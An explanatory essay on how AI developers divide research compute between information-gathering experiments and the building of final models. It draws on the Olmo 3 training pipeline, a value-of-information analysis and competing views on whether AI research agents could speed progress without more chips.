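# Experiments that gather information versus compute that builds the final model

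## What AI developers use research computing power for

Companies that develop large AI models use computing power to serve customers, as when a chatbot answers a question, and to do research and train new models. The computing power used for research and training is called research and development compute, or R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

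The company spends some of that money on experiments to learn what to build, and the rest on training the final model. A researcher who knew the best design in advance could skip the experiments but would still have to train the model. The split has become a practical question because AI systems now do a good part of the research themselves, and their labour can grow faster than the supply of chips.

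### How a model gets trained

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. For each batch of text, the model predicts each successive token (a word or fragment of a word). The run then measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A long run processes trillions of tokens.

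Before a training run starts, developers must choose the architecture (how the weights fit together), the data, the order of the stages, and settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). Together, these choices are called the recipe. The weights themselves can be produced only by running the training computation.

Few companies fully describe how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building the institute's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists much the same stages for state-of-the-art models in general. The table gives the timetable for the version of the larger Olmo 3 model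 that reasons at length before it answers.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 44.5 days, on 512 chips and later 1,024 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering | 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens with many long documents | about 1 day |
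| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, which it imitates | about 2 days |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | several days, with interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at problems, with a reward for success | about 5 days |

Pre-training takes most of the time and gives the model its general knowledge of language and facts. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Mid-training continues the same process on a small, carefully chosen body of text, and the long-context extension trains the model to handle long inputs.

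The last three stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers, which for a reasoning model include pages of written working. Preference optimisation needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better, and training then makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem without example answers, a program checks the result (for instance, by running tests on code), and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely.

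Reinforcement learning is unusual in having two separate computing workloads. A generator runs the model to produce attempts, and a trainer updates the weights. In Olmo 3, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and Morrison and colleagues found that the trainer's chips were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the generator. The generator does essentially the same work as a computer that serves customers, but for training.

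Alongside these stages, developers also use compute for two activities that don't change the model's weights. One is generating synthetic data, in which existing models write training examples for the new one. For Olmo 3, this took about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. The other is evaluation, in which developers test the model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) each time it moves to a new stage. Evaluation takes a lot of compute in post-training because reasoning models write a lot before answering.

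The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that directly produces a finished model. The table is a timetable for one such chain, though some of the work in it was done to gather information.

### The runs around the final run

Most developers settle a recipe by trying its parts on small models. Ettinger and colleagues worked out theirs on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. Their small experiments for comparing data used models of at most 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Since pre-training compute grows roughly with weights times tokens, the largest of these experiments would each have used roughly 1/1,800 of the compute of the full pre-training run.

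A weakness of small trials is that a small model may behave differently from a large one. Small models often do no better than chance on mathematics and coding benchmarks, in which case comparing their scores is uninformative. The Olmo team instead measured how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which changes well before the model starts getting answers right. A related tool is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's performance from smaller runs. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) recommends scaling laws for reducing the risk of expensive training.

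AI developers routinely train small models to compare training data. Magnusson (2025) writes in *DataDecide* that every AI laboratory has many small models behind the scenes, and he released a set that his team had trained on 25 different bodies of text. But these trials can mislead: in the experiments in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, minor changes to the training settings were enough to change which data appeared better. A developer who worries about this has a reason to repeat the trial or run it at a larger, more expensive scale.

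A hyperparameter search repeats the same training with different values to find the best settings. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. If the team had already known the best rate, it would have needed only one of those runs. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the need for such searches to the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which is too weak to predict which settings will suit a given base model.

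In an ablation, developers remove one component of a recipe, such as a data source or an architecture change, and repeat the training to see what difference it made. Without ablations, a team that has made ten changes at once knows whether the new recipe is better but has little idea why.

Derisking runs are experimental runs that prepare for a large final run. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the term this way and excludes these runs when it estimates the final run's cost. Derisking runs can be large themselves, since some problems appear only at scale.

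Some computing power goes to training runs that fail. A run can crash because of a hardware failure, its error can suddenly rise sharply, or it can finish but produce a model no better than the last one. The Olmo team lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability. Companies also train complete models that they never release, because the results disappoint or because the models were meant only for research.

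The size of the final run is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a model took to develop. Epoch AI estimated that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but thought it likely that GPT-5 took more to develop once the experiments are counted. Longer training pipelines widen the gap between the final run and the total, because each added stage has its own data and settings to choose. A developer who only pre-trains has one main cycle of experiments, whereas Morrison and colleagues counted at least six for Olmo 3.

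### GPU-hours, FLOP and dollars

Three units are commonly used to measure this work, and they do not always give consistent results. Most chips that train AI models are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The Olmo timetable of 56 days on 1,024 chips comes to about 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at a typical rental price of $2 an hour.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures the arithmetic actually done. Every chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second, and no real job reaches it, because the chip also waits for data to arrive from memory and from other chips. The fraction of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Denain and Wu connect the three units with one formula:

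cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

The cost estimates multiply the number of GPU-hours by a price. To get the GPU-hours, they assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team reached 41% for its larger model, but that figure covers only the time when training was running. At the team's reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the pre-training schedule took about 980,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble account for the difference, a fifth of the chips' time in a run that mostly went well.

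Experiments generally waste more computing power than final training runs. Chips sit idle between runs, and when a job fails, someone has to find the bug before the next one can start. Experiments can therefore make up a smaller share of a developer's compute when it is measured in FLOP than in GPU-hours. Suppose a developer gives 50 GPU-hours to experiments at 20% utilisation and 50 to a final run at 40%. The experiments take half the GPU-hours but only a third of the FLOP. If the developer also rents the chips for the experiments at $1.50 an hour and those for the final run at $2, the experiments take 43% of the money.

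Differences between chips also make shares of compute harder to compare. Morrison and colleagues report the 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate synthetic data separately, because Frontier uses a different make of chip and an hour on one make is not equivalent to an hour on the other. Company accounts are in dollars and training logs are in GPU-hours, so the two can give different percentages for the same work.

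### Why AI researchers make the question urgent

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems now contribute to all four, though unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents monitor training runs well but fail at three quarters of the harder coding tasks for the software that runs models.

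The amount of research work done by AI agents is rising quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human research staff. Before June the agents' total was below the humans', so the ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months. OpenAI's spending on computing power takes a year to triple, and Anthropic's quadruples in a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The comparison is crude because hours of running time are a poor guide to the quality of the work, the agents started from a low base, and the spending includes chips that serve customers. Still, a company can start more agents whenever it has chips to run them on, but it needs much longer to get new data centres.

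The agents also need chips to run on. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, if the agents use the most advanced models. If one in a thousand of them worked on AI research, at least 33,000 agents would be doing research around the clock, and running them would use some of the chips needed for their experiments.

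There is some evidence that computing power is already the scarce input for AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models almost at once. One week at one company is thin evidence, but this is what one would expect if researchers had experiments waiting to run. OpenAI also says that computing power limits progress, and that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

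A related worry is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better systems then improve it further, so that progress could accelerate even while the hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues expect at least some speed-up and note that a shortage of computing power could dampen it. The size of that effect depends on whether better researchers, human or artificial, can reach the same results with fewer experiments.

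R&D compute can be divided into information compute, which developers use to find out what they do not yet know, and building compute, which they would need to build the next model even if they already knew the right design choices. Better judgement can save only information compute, so the share used for building limits how much progress can speed up on the same hardware.

Several questions follow:

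- Which activities would remain for a developer with perfect foresight, meaning one who knew the best recipe in advance but not the finished weights?
- How much of today's research computing do informed people think is avoidable, and where exactly do they disagree?
- What can company accounts and the training logs of open models say about the split, given that neither records why a run took place?
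- How far can a better researcher get with fewer or smaller experiments?
- How much faster could progress go if only the building compute remained?

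## What perfect foresight would remove and what it would leave

A developer that already knew the best recipe could cancel some of its runs but would have to keep the rest. Sorting the runs by purpose is hard because many have two, and training itself also yields information. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is a good place to start because it gives an exact measure of an experiment's value.

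### What an experiment is worth

*Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) traces the value of information to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. His answer was the company's expected profit if it learns that bid before making its own, minus its expected profit if it doesn't. If the company would submit the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report is worth nothing.

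Health economists use the same method to decide which medical studies are worth paying for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a scheme to halve air pollution from traffic. The mean estimate is that the scheme would prevent 375 strokes a year, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 800. An authority that adopts the scheme only if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes a year would not adopt it now. Further research can help that authority only if it might show that the true number is above 500.

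The same holds for a training run: as a source of information, it has value only if its result could change a choice. The upper limit on that value is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max U] − max E[U]

U is the payoff from an option, max means taking the option with the highest payoff, and E means averaging over everything the decision maker doesn't know. In the first term the decision maker learns the truth before choosing, while in the second they choose using only the averages. No experiment can be worth more than the EVPI, since an experiment can at most reveal the whole truth.

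Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for its next model and two recipes to choose from. Recipe A is familiar and has a multiplier of 1, so 100 units of compute yield 100 units' worth of training. Recipe B is new and has a 30% chance of a multiplier of 2 and a 70% chance of a multiplier of 0.5. Its average multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, slightly below A's.

| What the lab does | Compute left for the final run | Expected worth of the final run |
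|---|---|---|
| Trains with A, without testing | 100 | 100 |
| Trains with B, without testing | 100 | 95 |
| Pays 10 for a decisive test of B, then uses the better recipe | 90 | 117 |
| Knows in advance which recipe is better | 100 | 130 |

Without a test, the lab should pick A. With foresight, it uses B in the 30% of cases where B is better and A in the other 70%, which gives an average multiplier of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The EVPI is therefore 130 − 100 = 30.

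The test is worth running only if it uses less than about 23 units of compute, not 30. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) equates the EVPI with the most a decision maker would pay for perfect information, which is right when the payment and the payoff are both in money. The test uses compute that the final run needs, and each unit the lab gives up would have been worth 1.3 units on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile only while (100 − units used by the test) × 1.3 is more than 100.

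Most real tests are not decisive. Suppose that a trial on a small model gives the right answer about B 80% of the time. A lab that followed the result would sometimes train with B when B was bad and sometimes miss a good B, and its average multiplier would be 1.17. Even if the trial used no compute, the lab would expect 117, the same as from a decisive test that uses a tenth of its compute. This is one reason for a developer to run large experiments even when small ones use very little compute. A trial that was right only 53% of the time would be useless, because the lab should train with A whatever the result.

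In every row of the table the lab still has to do the training. Foresight makes the final run worth more without making it unnecessary. The same is true if the lab has a fixed target and wants to spend as little as possible to reach it. To get a model worth 100, a lab with foresight needs 50 units if B is good and 100 if it isn't, or 85 on average. That is less than the 100 it would spend on A without knowing, but a long way from zero. (With a fixed target, a decisive test pays only up to a cost of 15.)

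Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies much the same reasoning to competition between companies. Even if smaller companies knew how to reproduce a leading model's innovations on the day of its release, they would still have to start a new training run and wait perhaps three months for it to finish, while the leaders moved further ahead.

### How much the developer knows in advance

In decision theory, "perfect information" means knowing everything that bears on the decision. Taken literally, that would include the weights of the finished model, and a developer that knew them would not need to train anything. So it matters exactly what a developer with foresight is assumed to know, and there are at least three possibilities.

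In the weakest form of perfect foresight, the developer knows the best training recipe but not how good the resulting model will be. It no longer needs ablations, hyperparameter searches, comparisons of training data, or derisking runs, though it still has to train the model.

Under a stronger assumption, the developer also knows how the finished model will score on every test it might run, including tests for dangerous behaviour, so it does not need to validate the model for its own purposes either. Scaling laws already give developers a crude version of this knowledge, but they predict some scores much better than others and are little help in predicting how a model will behave with real users.

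The strongest assumption is that the developer knows the finished model's weights. It could then skip training as well and write the weights to disk.

Training is a search for those weights. When the Olmo team trained its larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens, it was finding out which values of 32 billion numbers predict text well. If "gathering information" means learning anything one didn't already know, nearly all R&D compute gathers information, and the term no longer distinguishes experiments from final training.

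A recipe written out in full detail, including the order of the data and the random starting numbers, already determines the weights, apart from small numerical differences between chips. In the same way, a long multiplication determines its answer before anyone works it out. Classical decision theory ignores the computation that reasoning requires, so in that theory a decision maker who knew the recipe would also know the weights. Real developers have to do the computation, and that is mostly what building compute is used for.

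The claim that foresight saves only information compute is interesting only if foresight means knowing the recipe. If it means knowing the weights, all R&D compute is avoidable, but only because the developer would already have the model. Assuming that the developer knows the scores as well as the recipe is less extreme, but it adds only the developer's own validation to the savings. Experienced researchers can already partly predict the recipe, and they are often right about which learning rate will work well or whether a data source will help. Ettinger and colleagues set out the Olmo 3 recipe in a single paper, whereas the model's 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, would fill 64 gigabytes. Better judgement, human or artificial, could plausibly bring a developer closer to knowing the recipe in advance, but it won't let anyone guess the weights.

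Perfect foresight, then, means knowing only the best recipe among those the developer could have specified before training, given the kinds of method available to it. Without this limit, the best recipe would be to start from a particular set of 32 billion weights and stop immediately, so knowing the recipe would again include knowing the weights. The limit is also needed because there may be recipes nobody has yet thought of that would need a hundredth of the compute.

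A better recipe also reduces the compute needed for the final run, as recipe B does in the example when it works. A developer with better judgement can therefore save compute in two ways. It runs fewer experiments to find a given recipe, and it may find a recipe that builds the same model with less compute. An estimate of how much of a past budget was avoidable should separate these two savings. The natural way to do so is to take the model the developer actually produced and ask how much compute the developer would have needed to produce it if it had known from the beginning which choices were right.

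### Sorting the doubtful cases

A job is building compute if a developer that already knew the recipe would still have to run it to produce the model. A job run to find something out is information compute, whether or not the answer was useful. Saponati warns in *what if we make research compute-bound?* that a bad research process can use unlimited compute on experiments that cannot distinguish one hypothesis from another. Such experiments have no information value, but they are still information compute, and the easiest kind to save.

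Few of the activities that developers report fall wholly on one side.

| Activity | Building compute | Information compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning and fine-tuning | The run whose weights the developer keeps | The same run at other settings |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts that train the final model | Attempts that only serve to compare rewards or settings |
| Synthetic data | Text that the final run learns from | Trial batches and text that the developer throws away |
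| Evaluation | Grading that supplies the reward during training | Scoring of models to compare recipes or check the result |
| Safety work | Training the model to behave safely | Testing how it behaves |
| Failed runs | Work repeated after hardware faults | Runs that fail because the recipe was wrong |
| A large run that is both product and experiment | The compute the right recipe would have needed | Whatever a better recipe would have saved |
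| An unreleased model | A teacher that the final model needs | A model trained to see how well an idea works |

Hyperparameter tuning and fine-tuning look identical in a job log, because each job starts from a base model and adjusts its weights for a day or two. In the Olmo team's search over four learning rates, three of the runs served only to show which rate was best, so 27,648 GPU-hours went to gathering information and 9,216 to building the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could use software to tag every job on a cluster by type, which would be a great improvement on what is public now. But a "post-training" tag would cover all four runs, so someone would also have to record which run's weights the developer went on to use.

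Reinforcement learning is confusing for a different reason. Researchers in that field call a model's varied attempts at a problem exploration, which sounds like gathering information, but the attempts explore the space of possible weights. They depend on the weights at that moment in training, so nobody could write them down in advance, even knowing every setting. Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, so they count these attempts as part of it, even though most of the work involves running the model.

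Synthetic data is more contentious. A company with perfect foresight would still need it, but Denain and Wu list generating it, alongside experiments and unreleased models, among the ways companies use compute before the final run begins. The recipe includes which existing model should write the examples and with what instructions, which a developer can specify in a few lines. The billions of words that the model writes are more like the weights, because the only way to get them is to do the computation.

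European regulators take a similar view in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count a model's training compute under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include all the compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, including synthetic data generation, pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission wants to measure how much computation went into a model, which is slightly different from asking how much a developer with foresight could have avoided, but the two approaches treat synthetic data in nearly the same way.

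Perfect foresight would remove only some of the compute used on data that a developer generates and then discards. Developers often generate several versions of a dataset, or filter out most of the examples, before the final run. A developer that knew in advance which instructions would produce useful text would have skipped the rejected versions, so the compute used on them is information compute. But foresight about the recipe wouldn't remove routine filtering. If the best available method is to generate ten solutions to each problem and keep the correct ones, the nine or so failures are part of the method. This distinction can affect how a lot of compute is classified. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took more chip-hours than the whole 56-day training timetable, though on a different make of chip.

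Perfect foresight about the recipe would remove only part of evaluation. A developer would no longer need benchmark scores to compare recipes, but it would still want to test the finished model, since knowing that a recipe is the best available doesn't tell it how good the model is. These tests count as information compute because the developer runs them to learn something, so it would still use slightly more than its building compute. How much more depends on how long the model's answers are and how many tests the developer runs.

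Most safety testing belongs here too. The best available recipe may still produce a model that the developer should not release, so the developer has to check. However much compute a safety test uses, it has information value for the developer only if some outcome would lead the developer to delay the release, add safeguards or retrain the model.

The test may still be useful to regulators, customers and independent auditors, who don't share the developer's foresight and have good reason not to take its word. Chan and colleagues, discussing figures that companies might publish about AI research, note that outsiders would struggle to verify them and propose that independent organisations help corroborate the results. Compute that a developer spends on producing evidence for outsiders fits neither of the two categories, because it isn't needed to produce the model and tells the developer nothing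 new. Better foresight wouldn't remove this compute, even if the developer knew the weights in advance. Estimates of how far better judgement could reduce compute should therefore count it with the compute that builds the model, though the amount is likely to be small.

How to classify a failed run depends on why it failed. Knowing the right recipe doesn't stop chips from breaking, so most of the time the Olmo team lost to engineering trouble during pre-training counts as building compute. A run whose error shoots up because the learning rate was too high counts as information compute, since a developer who knew the right recipe wouldn't have chosen that rate. So does a complete model that turns out no better than the last one. Software bugs are hard to place because a correct recipe doesn't guarantee correct code, but a researcher good enough to know the recipe would presumably make fewer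 mistakes in writing it. Idle chip time counts as information compute between experiments and as building compute during the final run.

The large run that is both product and experiment is probably the most important of these cases, because such runs are expensive. Developers learn something from every flagship model about how the recipe behaves at full scale. This alone doesn't make the run information compute, since the developer needed the model anyway and got the information at no extra cost.

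The analysis changes if the prospect of learning affects what the developer chooses to train. Suppose the lab in the example will train two models in succession, each with 100 units, and cannot test recipe B separately. If it uses A both times, it gets a total performance of 200. If it uses B for the first model, it expects only 95 from that model, but it then knows which recipe is better and expects 130 from the second, for a total of 225. The lab should therefore start with B, even though it looks worse, because it gives up 5 units of expected performance on the first model to gain 30 on the second.

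Whether any of that first run was avoidable depends on how it turns out. If B is good, the lab used the right recipe and the entire run is building compute. If B is bad, the lab used 100 units on a model that it could have made with 50 under A, so half of the run's compute went to learning that B is bad. Either way, the developer would record 100 units for a final training run. The final run's compute can therefore overstate building compute, but it can also understate it because it leaves out synthetic data generation and other necessary preparation.

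Denain and Wu treat unreleased models as exploration, which is right if the developer trained the model to see whether an idea worked. But an unreleased model can also serve as a teacher. In distillation, developers train a model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, which may never be released. If the best recipe calls for a teacher, a developer with perfect foresight would still have to train it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission likewise includes the compute that went into the original model in the total for a distilled model.

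A single teacher may help train several models over a year or more. Adding all of its compute to each model's total would count the same compute repeatedly, so it makes more sense to count it once for the whole group. Similarly, when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's compute only once.

### Compute that runs AI researchers

The division of R&D compute into information and building compute is complete only if humans do the thinking. When human researchers choose the experiments and write the code, the developer pays them salaries, and their work doesn't appear in the compute budget. AI agents do the same work on chips. The compute that runs them is part of R&D compute, but it is used for neither experiments nor training runs, so it needs a third category.

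Chan and colleagues would like companies to report how much compute they use for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, external deployment and internal inference. Internal inference means running models inside the company, for example as coding and research agents. They expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, and recommend comparing it with the compute that serves customers. Much faster growth in internal inference is a sign that AI is taking over more of the research, whereas equal growth in both may only mean that the company is getting bigger.

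The foresight test also applies within this category. If the developer already knew the recipe, agents would not be needed to propose ideas and design experiments, but they would still be needed to write the code for the final run or watch it for faults. The more important reason to count this compute separately is that it is used to improve judgement. An AI system that can work out from existing evidence which recipe is better uses some of the lab's compute but saves the lab an experiment.

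In the example, a decisive test uses 10 units of compute and leaves the lab with an expected result of 117. If an agent could reach the same certainty with 6 units of reasoning, the lab would have 94 units left for the final run and an expected result of about 122. If the reasoning took 15 units, the expected result would be only about 110, and the lab should run the test instead. An estimate that counts the experiments saved but ignores the compute the agents use will overstate what the lab gains from better judgement. This problem did not arise with human researchers, because a lab could hire another good one without giving up any chips.

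Agents can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for building and 40 for experiments, so its building share is 60%. If it then moves much of its research work from staff to agents, which use another 20 units, the building share falls to 50%, although the final run and the experiments are the same size as before. Someone who saw only the new percentage might wrongly conclude that the developer had become more dependent on experiments or now had more to gain from foresight.

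## Three views on how much research compute is avoidable

Writers disagree widely about how much research compute is avoidable. Some think better judgement could free most R&D compute. Others think little of it is avoidable, because nobody can learn what works without running experiments. A few think each company chooses how to split its compute between gathering information and building the final model. No standard text sets out any of these positions in full. Most of the writers address a related question, whether a shortage of chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion, so a reader has to piece together each position from several sources.

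### Better judgement could free most of it

Denain and Wu distinguish exploration (finding out what works) from execution (the final training run), and find that exploration takes most of the money at the companies they studied. They therefore reason that a competitor who learns what works from the leader could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. Both companies need roughly the same final run, so the saving comes from exploration. A researcher who could work out the same answers unaided would save just as much.

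John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly thinks that a few people with full hindsight could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5 as early as 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a write-up of an interview. GPT-3.5 powered the first ChatGPT in 2022. His remark is about people and years, so it has little bearing on chip-hours.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how better judgement could save compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he considers what a company could do with a vast supply of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips:

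- run experiments at a smaller scale and extrapolate from them
- design much better experiments
- stop experiments early wherever possible
- come up with better ideas for algorithms and for whole new approaches
- optimise every part of the system that turns chips into trained models

The Olmo team's search over four learning rates illustrates what early stopping could save. If the ranking had been clear after nine of the 36 hours, stopping the three losing runs then would have saved three quarters of the GPU-hours that knowing the best learning rate in advance would have saved.

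Better algorithms and a better-optimised system would also reduce the compute needed for the final run, so part of the saving Davidson expects from abundant labour is in building the final model.

He also argues that a company can run more experiments without more chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. It also may not need every kind of research to speed up, because a shortage of chips would block progress only if it blocked every route. The company could, for instance, improve the tools and instructions around an existing model, or have models produce data that trains better models.

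Much of this is informed guesswork. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

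### Running the experiment in one's head

Davidson also describes an extreme case, which he tentatively credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Training a neural network is only arithmetic, so an unlimited number of AI thinkers could do the arithmetic in their heads and get the result of any experiment without running it. Davidson accepts that this is infeasible in practice, but he uses it to argue that thought can in principle fully replace compute, and that any model in which compute always puts a hard ceiling on research must therefore be wrong at the limit.

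The largest of the Olmo team's small data experiments trained a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. If all 8 billion people alive each did one operation a second, they would need about 2,400 years to do the same arithmetic.

AI thinkers have the further problem that they run on chips themselves. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations to write one token. Even if it needed only one token to work out each operation in the experiment, thinking the experiment through would use 200 billion times as much compute as running it.

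The example therefore works only if thinking uses no compute. It also applies to final runs as much as to experiments, since the same thinkers could work through the final training run and write down the finished weights. So it is no reason to think that information compute is easier to avoid than building compute.

*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the role of experiments in research, acknowledges that running experiments inside a perfect simulation is a bit like skipping them. In chemistry that could save a lot, because a calculation would replace slow physical work. A machine learning experiment is already a calculation, so an exact simulation would just repeat it. Any saving has to come from inexact reasoning, such as a mathematical argument or a trial on a small model, which takes fewer steps but may give the wrong answer.

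### Nobody can skip the experiments

Davidson presents the opposing case as a dialogue between a sceptic and an optimist. The sceptic says that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to know what works, and experiments take compute. In the sceptic's view, better planning helps up to a point, after which extra researchers make no difference. The optimist replies that progress could still be very fast once every experiment is as good as it can be. The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow down.

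Suppose better judgement cuts the number of experiments needed for each advance to a tenth, but every advance needs 50% more experiments than the one before. Six advances later, the lab needs more experiments per advance than it did before its judgement improved. The optimist's best reply is that the advances also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the sceptical case in economic terms in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think research effort and experimental data are complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other. If so, AI researchers could speed up progress only until the company ran short of compute and needed more chips.

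Their evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge. Among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three to four times a year. That fits the idea that experiments matter, but it doesn't establish how far good judgement could replace them. They also cite an estimate that labour and machinery are poor substitutes for each other in American manufacturing. Davidson objects that a factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise points out that researchers could design and select experiments more carefully instead of running more of them.

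Erdil and Barnett also note that decades of automating programming had not caused an explosion of research progress. They wrote this in early 2025, before AI agents were working more hours than human researchers at OpenAI, so their observation is weak evidence about what such agents can do.

The sceptics' best argument is that good judgement about which experiments to run is partly a product of past information compute. *You can't skip exploration* describes research taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Researchers acquire it largely by doing experiments in their own field, and it goes out of date as the field moves, which happens quickly in AI. A company that cut back too far on experiments would therefore gradually lose the judgement that let it cut back. The essay accepts that a better reasoner can learn more from each experiment, but not that it could do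 without experiments.

Researchers also disagree about how small a useful experiment can be. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, but a reply to it argues that the three largest all began at tiny scale.

### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, when AI coding tools mostly completed short pieces of code. Interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate,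 and the copies ran on additional chips.

Most of the five interviewees said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said work was already queued for compute. The interviewers also asked about specific ways to save time on experiments, including better designs and smaller scales, so an early version of Davidson's list was in use a year before he published it.

| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Faster experiments from better design | Faster experiments from smaller scale |
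|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years in 4 or 5 years | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | Some gain, but less than from removing bugs | More than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 2 to 5 times | Very large, with no figure |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

These are savings in time. If compute fell in proportion, smaller experiments would free about 5% of experiment compute by Researcher 1's estimate and 90% by Researcher 3's. Researcher 5's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, because they expected little from better design or smaller experiments but thought that ten years of progress might take one year.

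The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. One thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so picking more of those could gain a lot.

Both sides can claim support from the interviews. A 900-fold increase in labour produced a speed-up of only 2 to 20 times, which suggests that chips are a serious constraint. But a 20-fold speed-up without unusual growth in compute for experiments would mean that companies now get far less from their experiments than they could. The interviewers found the five interviewees through professional contacts and thought their views best represented those of researchers who expected quick progress.

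### Companies with slower and faster researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers what would happen if researchers were worse. It compares three imaginary companies that each use 10 million Nvidia H100 chip-years in total.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
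| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

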